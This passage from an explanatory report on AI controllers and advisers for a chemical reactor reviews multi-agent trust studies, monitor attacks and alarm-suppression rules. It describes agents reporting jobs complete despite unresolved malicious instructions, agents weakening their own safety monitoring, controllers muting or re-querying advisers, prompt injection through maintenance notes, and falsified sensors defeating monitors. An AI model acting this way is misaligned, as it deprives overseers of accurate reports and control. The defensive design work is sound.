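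*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the U.S. Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Wrong advice led to errors less than 10% of the time in both samples, far less often than in Skitka's experiment. But the study could measure only commission errors, and a plant operator may find it harder to keep watching when the adviser is silent than to reject wrong advice.

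Differences in measurement explain some of the variation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a strict measure that counts only cases in which a person switches from a correct judgment to the system's wrong answer. This separates the effect of the advice from mistakes the person would have made anyway. The study also notes that time pressure increased reliance on automation in some experiments and reduced it in others. A plant therefore can't assume either that a hurried operator will defer to the adviser or that they will ignore it.

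Adding an explanation to a warning may not help either. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

### Language models accept false reassurance

A language model that reads another program's output is in a similar position to the students. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to decide whether pieces of code contained a security flaw. They also gave each model notes from a code-analysis tool, some of which they had falsified. Some of the falsified notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that a check was missing from code that had already been repaired. The models could disprove either kind by reading the code.

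The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flaws with true notes and 64% when false assurances replaced them. False alarms improved its accuracy on repaired code. It correctly cleared 67% of that code with true notes and 79% with false alarms, apparently because the alarm made it look for the check, which it then found. In a follow-up with seven other models, false assurances shifted verdicts towards their claim by an average of 16 percentage points more than false alarms did. The size of this difference varied, and some models that flagged nearly everything were hardly misled.

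A controller may therefore need to scrutinize an adviser's message more closely when it says "the cooling is adequate" than when it says "the pump is failing". The study covers only code, which the models could check immediately. A false alarm about a pump might do more damage if the controller could not quickly refute it.

### TrustFork

In many AI agent systems, a language-model agent called an orchestrator delegates parts of a job to other language-model agents, called subagents, which report back. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether orchestrators rely on the evidence in these reports or on the identity of the subagent that sent them. Its benchmark, TrustFork, contains 1,890 tasks based on 30 scenarios. In one, a web page about programming contains a hidden instruction to delete a file.

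Each task has four subagents. One has a private goal to ignore the risk, carry out the attack or gain control of the work, while the other three serve the user. The orchestrator can change files only through a subagent it has authorised. It sees a list of the subagents, with labels that may be true, false or hidden. Depending on the task, it must consult at least one, exactly two or all four subagents.

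The researchers tested 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrator models with one of three harnesses, which are programs that run agents and pass messages between them. Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 were valid, meaning that the orchestrator had consulted the required number of subagents. Another language model judged the runs. In a sample of 96, it agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time on whether a subagent had kept control after being contradicted.

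When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 48.0% to 100% across systems. The paper reports 760 runs in which the orchestrator kept deferring to a subagent after the contradiction, or about 3% of valid runs, so the rates for some systems are probably based on few cases.

In one of these runs, a user asked for documentation of an installed tool that contained malicious instructions. The orchestrator gave subagent A permission to edit the files and asked subagent B to review them. B reported that the malicious instructions still worked, but had no power to fix the problem. The orchestrator then sent B's review to A, the subagent B had warned about, and let A decide how to resolve it. A left the instructions in place, and the orchestrator reported the job as complete.

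When one response recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was also available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. In tasks with at least one unsafe response, the orchestrator adopted unsafe advice 63.8% of the time when it chose how many subagents to consult and 33.5% of the time when it consulted all four. But the share of these tasks in which the risk spread to later stages of the work fell by only about five percentage points, from 28.6%. One reason is that some of the extra responses supported the risky one. Evidence contradicting it rose from 16.2% to 35.2% of tasks, but evidence supporting it also rose, from 39.0% to 64.5%.

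When all four subagents had responded and contradicting evidence had arrived, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the correction came before the first action and in 56.5% if it came afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harmful change remained in 96.1% of cases. The timing was not assigned at random, so the tasks with early corrections may also have been easier. Still, completed actions were rarely undone, which is a good reason to settle objections before acting.

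The orchestrator also obtained the risky response more often when the list falsely showed subagents from its own model family as outsiders and outsiders as family. It did so in 74.6% of tasks, compared with 25.9% when the labels were true. The risky response determined the action taken in 25.3% of tasks, up from 18.1%. In the paper's worked examples, the group of models behind the labels changed along with the labels, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

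### Three defences and what they cost

Mao and colleagues tested three defences, using only the MiniMax-M3 model as orchestrator. The first hid the subagents' identities. The second attested them, meaning software confirmed that each label matched the model behind it. The third required a subagent to gather fresh evidence, without changing anything, before each change to the files. In the table, harm is a score from 0 to 100 for the final state of the files, and higher is worse.

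| Defence | Harm, OpenCode | Harm, OpenClaw | Harm, Pi | Seconds per task (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 | 153, 285, 132 |
| Hide identities | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 | 270, 287, 160 |
| Attest identities | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 266, 269, 139 |
| Force a check | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 | 341, 370, 187 |

Hiding identities improved 20 of the 24 scores compared across the harnesses, including how well the orchestrator recognised security risks. But better decisions along the way did not reliably reduce the final harm, which fell only under OpenClaw and rose slightly under the other two harnesses.

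Attestation increased harm under all three harnesses, though only slightly under OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the label becoming more credible. Attestation confirms who gave the advice, but the advice can still be bad.

The forced check improved six of the eight scores under OpenCode and Pi, but worsened six of the eight under OpenClaw. It also more than doubled the time per task under OpenCode. An extra three minutes would fit within the reactor's 47-minute limit for checking a warning when a stop costs $500,000, but would use nearly half of the seven-minute limit when a stop costs $50,000.

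### What TrustFork shows about ignored warnings

The orchestrator in TrustFork is in charge of the subagents, so the benchmark mainly shows a superior trusting a subordinate too much. It is also somewhat relevant to ignored warnings, because a subagent that contradicts the risky response is in effect warning the orchestrator. But that warning is about another subagent's proposal, whereas the reactor's adviser would be objecting to the controller's own plan. TrustFork did not test whether a model takes objections to its own plan more or less seriously.

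TrustFork also provides little evidence about false warnings. The researchers built each task around a real risk, so an orchestrator that gave in to every safety objection would probably do well. In the reactor, the same policy would stop the plant for about 20 false alarms in every 1,000 shifts. A better test for a controller would mix true and false warnings in realistic proportions and count both kinds of error.

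The evidence that a primary controller would ignore warnings is therefore indirect. TrustFork shows that current models can receive a correct objection and still act against it, but the 72.0% figure does not estimate how often a primary controller would ignore its adviser.

### An authority label that reversed a medical decision

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested the effect of status by changing how some agents' instructions described a colleague. Five language-model agents handled an invented medical case in a fixed order:

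1. A data agent added risk scores to the patient's record.
2. A guideline agent recommended Plan A, the correct treatment.
3. An agent playing a senior clinician recommended Plan B, which was wrong. Its instructions made it favour common diagnoses and discount written data.
4. An auditor checked for allergies, treatments that the patient must not have, and dosing errors.
5. A summariser issued the final plan.

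In one condition, the instructions for the auditor and the summariser did not mention the clinician's standing. In the other, they described the clinician as highly experienced but noted that authorities can be wrong. The final plan was wrong in all ten runs with this description and in none of the ten without it.

Ten runs are enough to rule out chance as a plausible explanation. At 95% confidence, the true error rate is at least 74% with the description and at most 26% without it. Huang and colleagues call the failure deterministic, but ten runs are too few to establish that.

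The design also limits how far the result generalizes. The auditor's instructions confined it to procedural checks and discouraged new clinical reasoning, so it had little scope to reject Plan B on its merits. The clinician was always wrong, so the experiment can't show whether deferring to an experienced colleague would help on average. It does show that a correct recommendation and a general caution about authority may not be enough to prevent a wrong decision. In the reactor, a line in the adviser's instructions describing the primary controller as "proven over four years of operation" could have a similar effect.

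### When status replaces evidence

Designers need to separate a source's authority to command from its credibility. Pilots must follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even when air traffic control contradicts it, so they know in advance which command prevails. A language model judging whether a pump is failing must instead assess the pump's condition, and a source's rank is weak evidence of that.

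One remedy is to hide names and ranks from whoever weighs the evidence, as in TrustFork. But hiding everything would discard useful information, such as the fact that the adviser has its own vibration sensor. The reactor's software could show where each reading came from and hide which model interpreted it.

Telling a model to be sceptical is less dependable. Liu and Gao's best instruction raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 percentage points on their first set of code, but the gain did not recur on new data. They had more success when they used a model to check each of the tool's claims in a separate request, then gave the auditing model the results showing which claims had failed. On 300 new pairs of code samples, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points without reducing it under true evidence. The gain for a second model was about half as large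 and could have been due to chance.

### Warnings that never arrive

A warning can affect an orchestrator's decision only if the orchestrator receives it. In TrustFork, a safer response was visible to the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode, 51.3% under Pi and 20.0% under OpenClaw. The rate also depended on the model. Under OpenClaw, it was 61.0% for the orchestrator built on GLM-5.2 and 7.0% for the one built on MiniMax-M2.5.

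In one OpenClaw run, the orchestrator asked one subagent to inspect a software package and another to install it. The inspection hit a request limit and never returned a result, but the installation went ahead anyway. The orchestrator then confirmed that the files existed, although nobody had established that they were safe, and a subagent later ran the malicious program.

This may explain why the forced check did so little under OpenClaw. One remedy, which nobody has tested there, is to treat a missing answer as a failed check. The harness would hold any irreversible action until the answer arrived. If none arrived by a deadline, it would apply a default the designers had chosen in advance. In the reactor, the adviser's warnings could also go directly to the operator's screen, so a fault in the controller's message queue would not stop them.

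### Early commitment

A system that has chosen a course may only adjust its plan when new evidence should lead it to abandon the plan. Huang and colleagues tested this with three agents that traded shares. The agents' main objective was to protect the user's money, and their second was to follow the user's strategy. In six runs, the user told them never to sell shares in a certain company. News then arrived that the chief executive had resigned over an accounting scandal, and the share price fell from $100 to $55 before trading stopped. In four of the six runs, the agents never sold. In six other runs, where the user had wrongly expected a takeover, the agents sold, but only after the price had collapsed.

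An instruction can include the conditions that cancel it. "Keep the reactor at full load" leaves the controller to decide whether a warning is serious enough to override the order. Adding "unless the coolant is more than 5 °C warmer than expected" gives the controller a condition it can test. Neither team tested this remedy, and it works only for dangers the designers can foresee.

Liu and Gao cite earlier experiments in which asking people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. An operator could likewise record a judgement of the pump's condition before seeing the controller's response to the warning. This takes time, so it suits slow wear better than a sudden loss of coolant.

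### A good record that hides a bad process

Under OpenCode, the orchestrators built on Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2.6 left the least harm, with scores of 12.6 and 13.6. They also acted on contradicted risky responses most often, in 92.0% and 100% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol did so in only 48.6% of cases but left more harm, with a score of 20.5. Across all 16 systems, the two measures are only weakly correlated, at about 0.14.

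Luck is one reason. In one TrustFork run, the agents installed a cleaning tool that contained destructive commands and ran it in its "safe mode". That mode also contained a dangerous deletion command, but the command removed nothing because the workspace had no matching folders. On another computer, the same decisions could have deleted the user's files.

The reactor could build up a good record in the same way. Because pump failures are rare, a controller that ignores every warning will still usually go a month without an accident. Plant staff should therefore review the controller's decisions as well as the outcomes. They should also record whether each warning reached the controller and whether it arrived before an irreversible action.

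Staged warnings would provide evidence sooner. Skitka's experiment tested people this way by including events whose right response was already known. Plant staff could test the controller in a simulator with a mix of true warnings, false warnings and hazards that the adviser doesn't report. The test would have to be fairly large, because even after 60 correct responses in a row, the controller might still ignore about 5% of true warnings.

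## Corrupted warnings and control over the advisory model itself

Staged warnings show how a controller handles ordinary errors, but a real plant also has to withstand deliberate ones. An outsider could falsify data so that the adviser gives a false warning, or gives none when the pump is failing. The primary controller could also weaken the adviser, for example by muting it or changing its instructions.

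### When someone falsifies the measurements

The ordinary Simplex guarantee assumes that the monitor has accurate information about the machinery. Some later versions allow for random sensor errors, because engineers can measure how often these occur. Engineers cannot measure an error rate for an attacker, who chooses when a reading is wrong and by how much.

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, worked out when the guarantee holds despite falsified readings. The example is a simulated mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances the load across six cells (the areas served by base stations). A fallback controller takes over before a cell becomes overloaded. Some measurements come from customers' phones, which an attacker may own, and others come from counters inside the base stations. The problem is timely because networks increasingly run several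 AI controllers at once, and Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, found no unified way to assure their combined behaviour.

Suppose the attacker can falsify *q* measurements, and nobody knows which. The monitor can still tell safe from unsafe if, no matter which 2*q* measurements are removed, the rest are enough to do so.

Two-out-of-three voting is the simplest case. Tolerating one false thermometer requires three thermometers, and tolerating two requires five, because the accurate ones must outnumber the false ones. Al-Eryani's condition extends this reasoning to sensors that measure different things, which the monitor relates using a model of how load moves between cells.

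When the condition fails, a safe state and an unsafe state can produce exactly the same readings, so a faster computer or a better detector can't tell them apart. One more falsified measurement can therefore remove the guarantee altogether, whereas a slightly noisier sensor makes a system only slightly less safe.

A monitor in this position can still protect the machinery by switching to the fallback whenever any state that fits the readings is too close to the limit. In one simulated attack, a monitor that acted on the attacker's preferred explanation never switched, and the load deviation reached 53 times the safe limit. A monitor following the cautious rule switched in time, and the deviation peaked at 58% of the limit. A conventional averaging monitor also switched in time, so this attack would not defeat every existing design. But the cautious rule lets an attacker trigger the fallback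 at will by pushing the system close enough to the limit.

### What a few trusted sensors add

The simulated network tolerated one falsified phone measurement out of six with two trusted counters, and all six with three. Three counters were enough to determine the load in every cell, so the monitor could ignore the phones. If the attacker might have corrupted the counters too, the network would have tolerated only two false measurements out of the nine. The gain therefore depends on knowing which sensors the attacker can't reach.

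The counters' positions also matter, since two neighbouring counters gave better protection than two far apart. Al-Eryani treats this as a reason to calculate the best positions, not as a general rule. The monitor can also tolerate more false readings when it checks a narrower condition. When safety depended only on the total load, the tolerable number rose from one to three.

Engineers can easily overestimate this number. When Al-Eryani estimated the network's equations from recorded data, a small error raised the calculated number from one to three, although the network was no better protected. Engineers can avoid this by counting a sensor combination only if it distinguishes the states by a clear margin.

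In the reactor, the trusted sensors might be a few thermometers and flow meters wired directly to the arbiter, with no connection to the office network. If their readings alone are enough to show whether the cooling is adequate, the fallback will work even if all the adviser's data are false. They would not reveal a worn bearing three weeks before it fails, so the adviser's early warnings would still be vulnerable to false data.

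Signed readings solve only part of the problem, because a signature shows which sensor a reading came from but not whether conditions at the sensor are normal. Al-Eryani also simulated an attacker whose phones created real extra traffic and reported it accurately. The monitor detected the danger and correctly switched to the fallback. The fallback handled two extra sessions per period but not five, because it could not shed load fast enough.

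Most of the numbers come from one simplified six-cell network, and Al-Eryani claims only that the mechanisms apply more widely. The main proof also assumes that the measurements have no noise and that the attacker always falsifies the same ones.

### Why agreement between agents is not enough

One proposal for governing AI agents in phone networks scores each agent by how well its reports match what the other agents expect. If the monitor reads only the agents' messages, an attacker can reach everything it measures. By Al-Eryani's condition, it then can't tolerate even one corrupted channel.

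This can happen even when no agent lies. In a test with five agents, each drew the correct conclusion from the data it received, but some of the data were false. No agent's trust score fell below 0.48, even as the network left its safe range. The same scoring method worked well against an agent that was simply wrong, lowering its score from 1.00 to 0.02.

An arbiter in the reactor would have the same weakness if it only compared the controller's messages with the adviser's, since both models read the same flow meter. The arbiter needs at least one physical measurement that reaches it by another route.

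### False warnings as a means of sabotage

Someone who wants to harm a plant could also exploit the adviser's power to stop it. If the adviser can stop the reactor without confirmation, and each stop costs $500,000, one false warning a week would cost $26 million a year, more than the cost of five runaways. The attacker would only need access to something the adviser reads, not to the valves.

For a language model, this could include the maintenance notes. Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input that the model then follows as an instruction. CISA and its partner agencies list it among the risks of AI in industrial plants. The plant can limit who may write notes, record who wrote each one, and require supporting evidence from a sensor before a note can trigger a stop.

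False warnings can also hide true ones. In the earlier example, the adviser gives about 21 warnings in 1,000 shifts, of which 4.5% are true. If an attacker adds 74 false warnings, the share of true ones falls to 1%. With three shifts a day, that takes only one extra warning every four or five days. A plant that can't tell true warnings from false ones then has no financial reason to stop for any of them, even when a stop costs just $50,000.

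A rate limit caps the damage a corrupted adviser can do. For example, the adviser might be allowed to stop the reactor once, then not again until a person has reviewed that stop. An attacker could use up this allowance just before a real failure, so the limit should apply only to the adviser's power to stop the reactor. Its later warnings should still reach the operator, and the fallback should keep its own sensors and triggers.

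The plant can also require separate evidence for a stop, such as both a warning and a hot pump housing. An attacker would then have to falsify both sources to cause a stop, but only one to prevent a necessary stop. Graded responses reduce this conflict, because weak evidence can justify a minor precaution while a more disruptive one needs stronger evidence.

| Evidence | Response in the reactor |
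|---|---|
| The adviser's warning alone | Lower the feed to 80% for 30 minutes and alert the operator |
| A warning and a hot housing, measured by a directly wired sensor | Stop the feed |
| Loss of coolant flow on two of three trusted meters, with or without a warning | Switch to the fallback controller at once |

Suppose half an hour at 80% feed costs $1,000. An attacker who caused a false warning every day would cost the plant $365,000 a year, less than the cost of one ruined batch.

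Missing warnings need different defences. The adviser can send a status message every minute, and software outside the controller can alert the operator if one doesn't arrive. This would reveal a broken connection but not a stream of false, normal-looking data, so staff also need to compare the adviser's inputs with trusted sensors. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against vibration, temperature or voltage readings, and against what they see and hear.

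### Who may silence an industrial alarm

An attacker who gains influence over the primary controller can also use its power to mute the adviser. Even without an attacker, the controller may mute warnings that get in the way of its task. Process plants face a similar problem, since operators sometimes have good reasons to silence an alarm, and they already have rules for it.

The main references are the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and the industry guide EEMUA 191 (*Alarm Systems*, fourth edition, 2024). *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from the British safety regulator HSE, lists the British edition of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice.

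Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) describes three ways to suppress an alarm under ISA-18.2.

| Method | Who suppresses the alarm | For how long | Record and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving | Usually the operator | A preset period, after which the alarm returns | A display lists every shelved alarm |
| Suppression by design | Logic that engineers have set up in advance | While the plant is in a defined state, such as shut down | Engineers review and authorise changes to the logic |
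| Out of service | Staff, usually by hand, for repair or testing | Until the work and any required tests are complete | Staff record the reason and any temporary alarms, and check the full list before restarting equipment |

Siemens adds that IEC 62682 requires traceability, which its own control system supports by letting the operator enter a reason. The system should automatically record who changed a setting, when, and the old and new values. Engineers should also periodically compare the running settings with an approved database. The comparison would reveal, for example, a limit changed from 10.0 to 99.99, which could effectively disable an alarm that is still switched on.

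The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) distinguishes suppression, which removes an alarm from the main displays but keeps it available elsewhere, from filtering, which makes it unavailable everywhere. The directorate advises against filtering and wants suppressed alarms to stay in the log so that investigators can find them. It regards shelving as a last resort for nuisance alarms that better design has failed to remove.

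US law requires some of these reviews. eCFR's *Control room management* requires pipeline companies to identify, at least once a month, safety-related points with inhibited alarms, false alarms or manually entered values left in place longer than the work required. Companies must also check safety-related alarm limits at least once a year and keep records for inspectors.

### Applying the rules to an AI controller

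The alarm rules were written mainly for human operators, but they apply fairly well to an AI controller. The limits below are suggestions for the reactor and do not come from the standards.

| What the controller wants to do | Closest alarm practice | Suggested limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mute a warning | Shelving | 30 minutes, with a reason, while the warning stays on the operator's screen |
| Raise the adviser's warning threshold | Changing an alarm limit | The controller may propose a change, but an engineer must approve it |
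| Rewrite the adviser's instructions | Changing the alarm configuration | An engineer approves the new wording after testing it on recorded failures |
| Filter the adviser's inputs or messages | Alarm filtering | Forbidden, although the controller may sort its own copy of the messages |
| Switch the adviser off | Taking an alarm out of service | Staff decide, and arrange other checks until the adviser is running again |

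A time limit restrains software less than it restrains a person. An operator who shelves the same alarm every half hour will probably get tired of it and call maintenance, but a controller can renew a 30-minute mute 15 times and silence the adviser for an eight-hour shift. MCAS had the same flaw, since its limit applied to each movement and not to the total. The plant should cap the total time, for example at one hour per shift for warnings about the same pump.

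Raising the threshold can look like an improvement when it isn't. Suppose it cuts the adviser's false-alarm rate from 2% to 1% but also lowers the detection rate from 95% to 80%. The share of warnings that are true rises from 4.5% to 7.4%. If the plant stops at every warning and a stop costs $50,000, it saves about $500,000 in false alarms per 1,000 shifts. But over the same period the adviser misses an extra 0.15 hazards on average, at an expected cost of $750,000. A controller trained to maximise output might still favour the change, because the plant saves money every month, while a runaway may happen only once in many years.

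New instructions can also suppress warnings without changing any number. A reasonable-sounding instruction such as "Report only urgent problems" could exclude a warning about a bearing that will last another three weeks. Engineers can run the adviser with the old and new wording on the same recorded failures and count how many warnings disappear.

The controller could also ask again. As CISA and its partners note, developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose the adviser warns about a particular failing pump 80% of the time. If the controller asks three times and accepts any all-clear, it has a 49% chance of getting one, assuming the answers are independent. The plant can prevent this by keeping the first warning open until new evidence contradicts it, and by logging every answer.

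Written instructions alone are a weak way to enforce these limits. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Software outside the controller should hold the permissions, so that a request to mute the adviser for two hours fails however the controller interprets its task. The log should also identify the controller separately from human users, so an investigator can tell whether a person or the model silenced a warning.

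### Why the controller needs some control

A controller with no power over its adviser's messages could make the plant less safe. One fault often sets off many alarms. A failed distillation column may generate tens or hundreds, and ISA (2019) notes that such floods may still occur in plants that follow the basic practices in ISA-18.2. Siemens considers an average of up to two alarms every ten minutes manageable and treats more than ten in that time as a flood. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate warns that more than ten a minute during a major upset will very likely make operators stop using the alarm system. Operators at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales abandoned theirs as a hindrance in 1994, during the upset that led to an explosion and fire.

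An adviser that reads dozens of sensors could flood the controller with warnings. When the reactor switches from pump A to pump B, the flow through pump A stops, its motor current falls to zero and the vibration pattern changes. The adviser might send a separate warning about each change. The controller ordered the switch, so it has the information to recognise these warnings as expected. It can also delay a routine message while it deals with a more serious one.

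It is safer for the controller to tell the adviser about the switch in advance, so the adviser can take it into account, than to mute the adviser. But false information from the controller could then suppress a true warning, so the arbiter should confirm from the equipment itself that pump A has stopped and pump B is running.

### Granting that control within limits

Suppression by design is a good way to give the controller limited authority over warnings. Before the plant starts up, engineers list the warnings that each planned operation normally causes. For a pump change, the list might include low flow and low current on the pump that is stopping. The controller can then group these warnings into one message for up to 15 minutes. It can't add warnings to the list while the plant is running.

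Some warnings should always get through. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate calls alarms that must remain visible even during an overload "key alarms", and they include all important safety-related alarms. During an emergency shutdown, for example, a system following its guidance would hide the expected low-pressure alarms but show the alarm for a valve that fails to close. The reactor's list of key warnings would include loss of flow on pump B, high reactor temperature and any failure of the emergency cooling.

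Suppose the controller starts a pump change at 14:00 and the adviser sends 30 warnings in the next five minutes. Of these, 28 are on the approved list, so the operator sees a single line, "28 expected warnings from pump change", which opens to show them all. The other two warnings, that pump B is vibrating and that the coolant is 6 °C warmer than expected, appear immediately. The coolant warning also ends the grouping early, because engineers have set a limit of 5 °C above the expected temperature for a normal pump change.

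The second edition of IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), covers automatic changes of this kind in its clauses on suppression and on changes that programs make to alarm settings.

The monthly review should check whether the controller is muting the right warnings. If 4.5% of the warnings it lets through are true, and about the same share of those it mutes are true, it is identifying false warnings no better than chance. Because true warnings are rare, engineers should also stage pump failures in simulated floods and count how many of the resulting warnings the controller mutes. If it mutes even one key warning, they should withdraw its power to mute until they find the cause.
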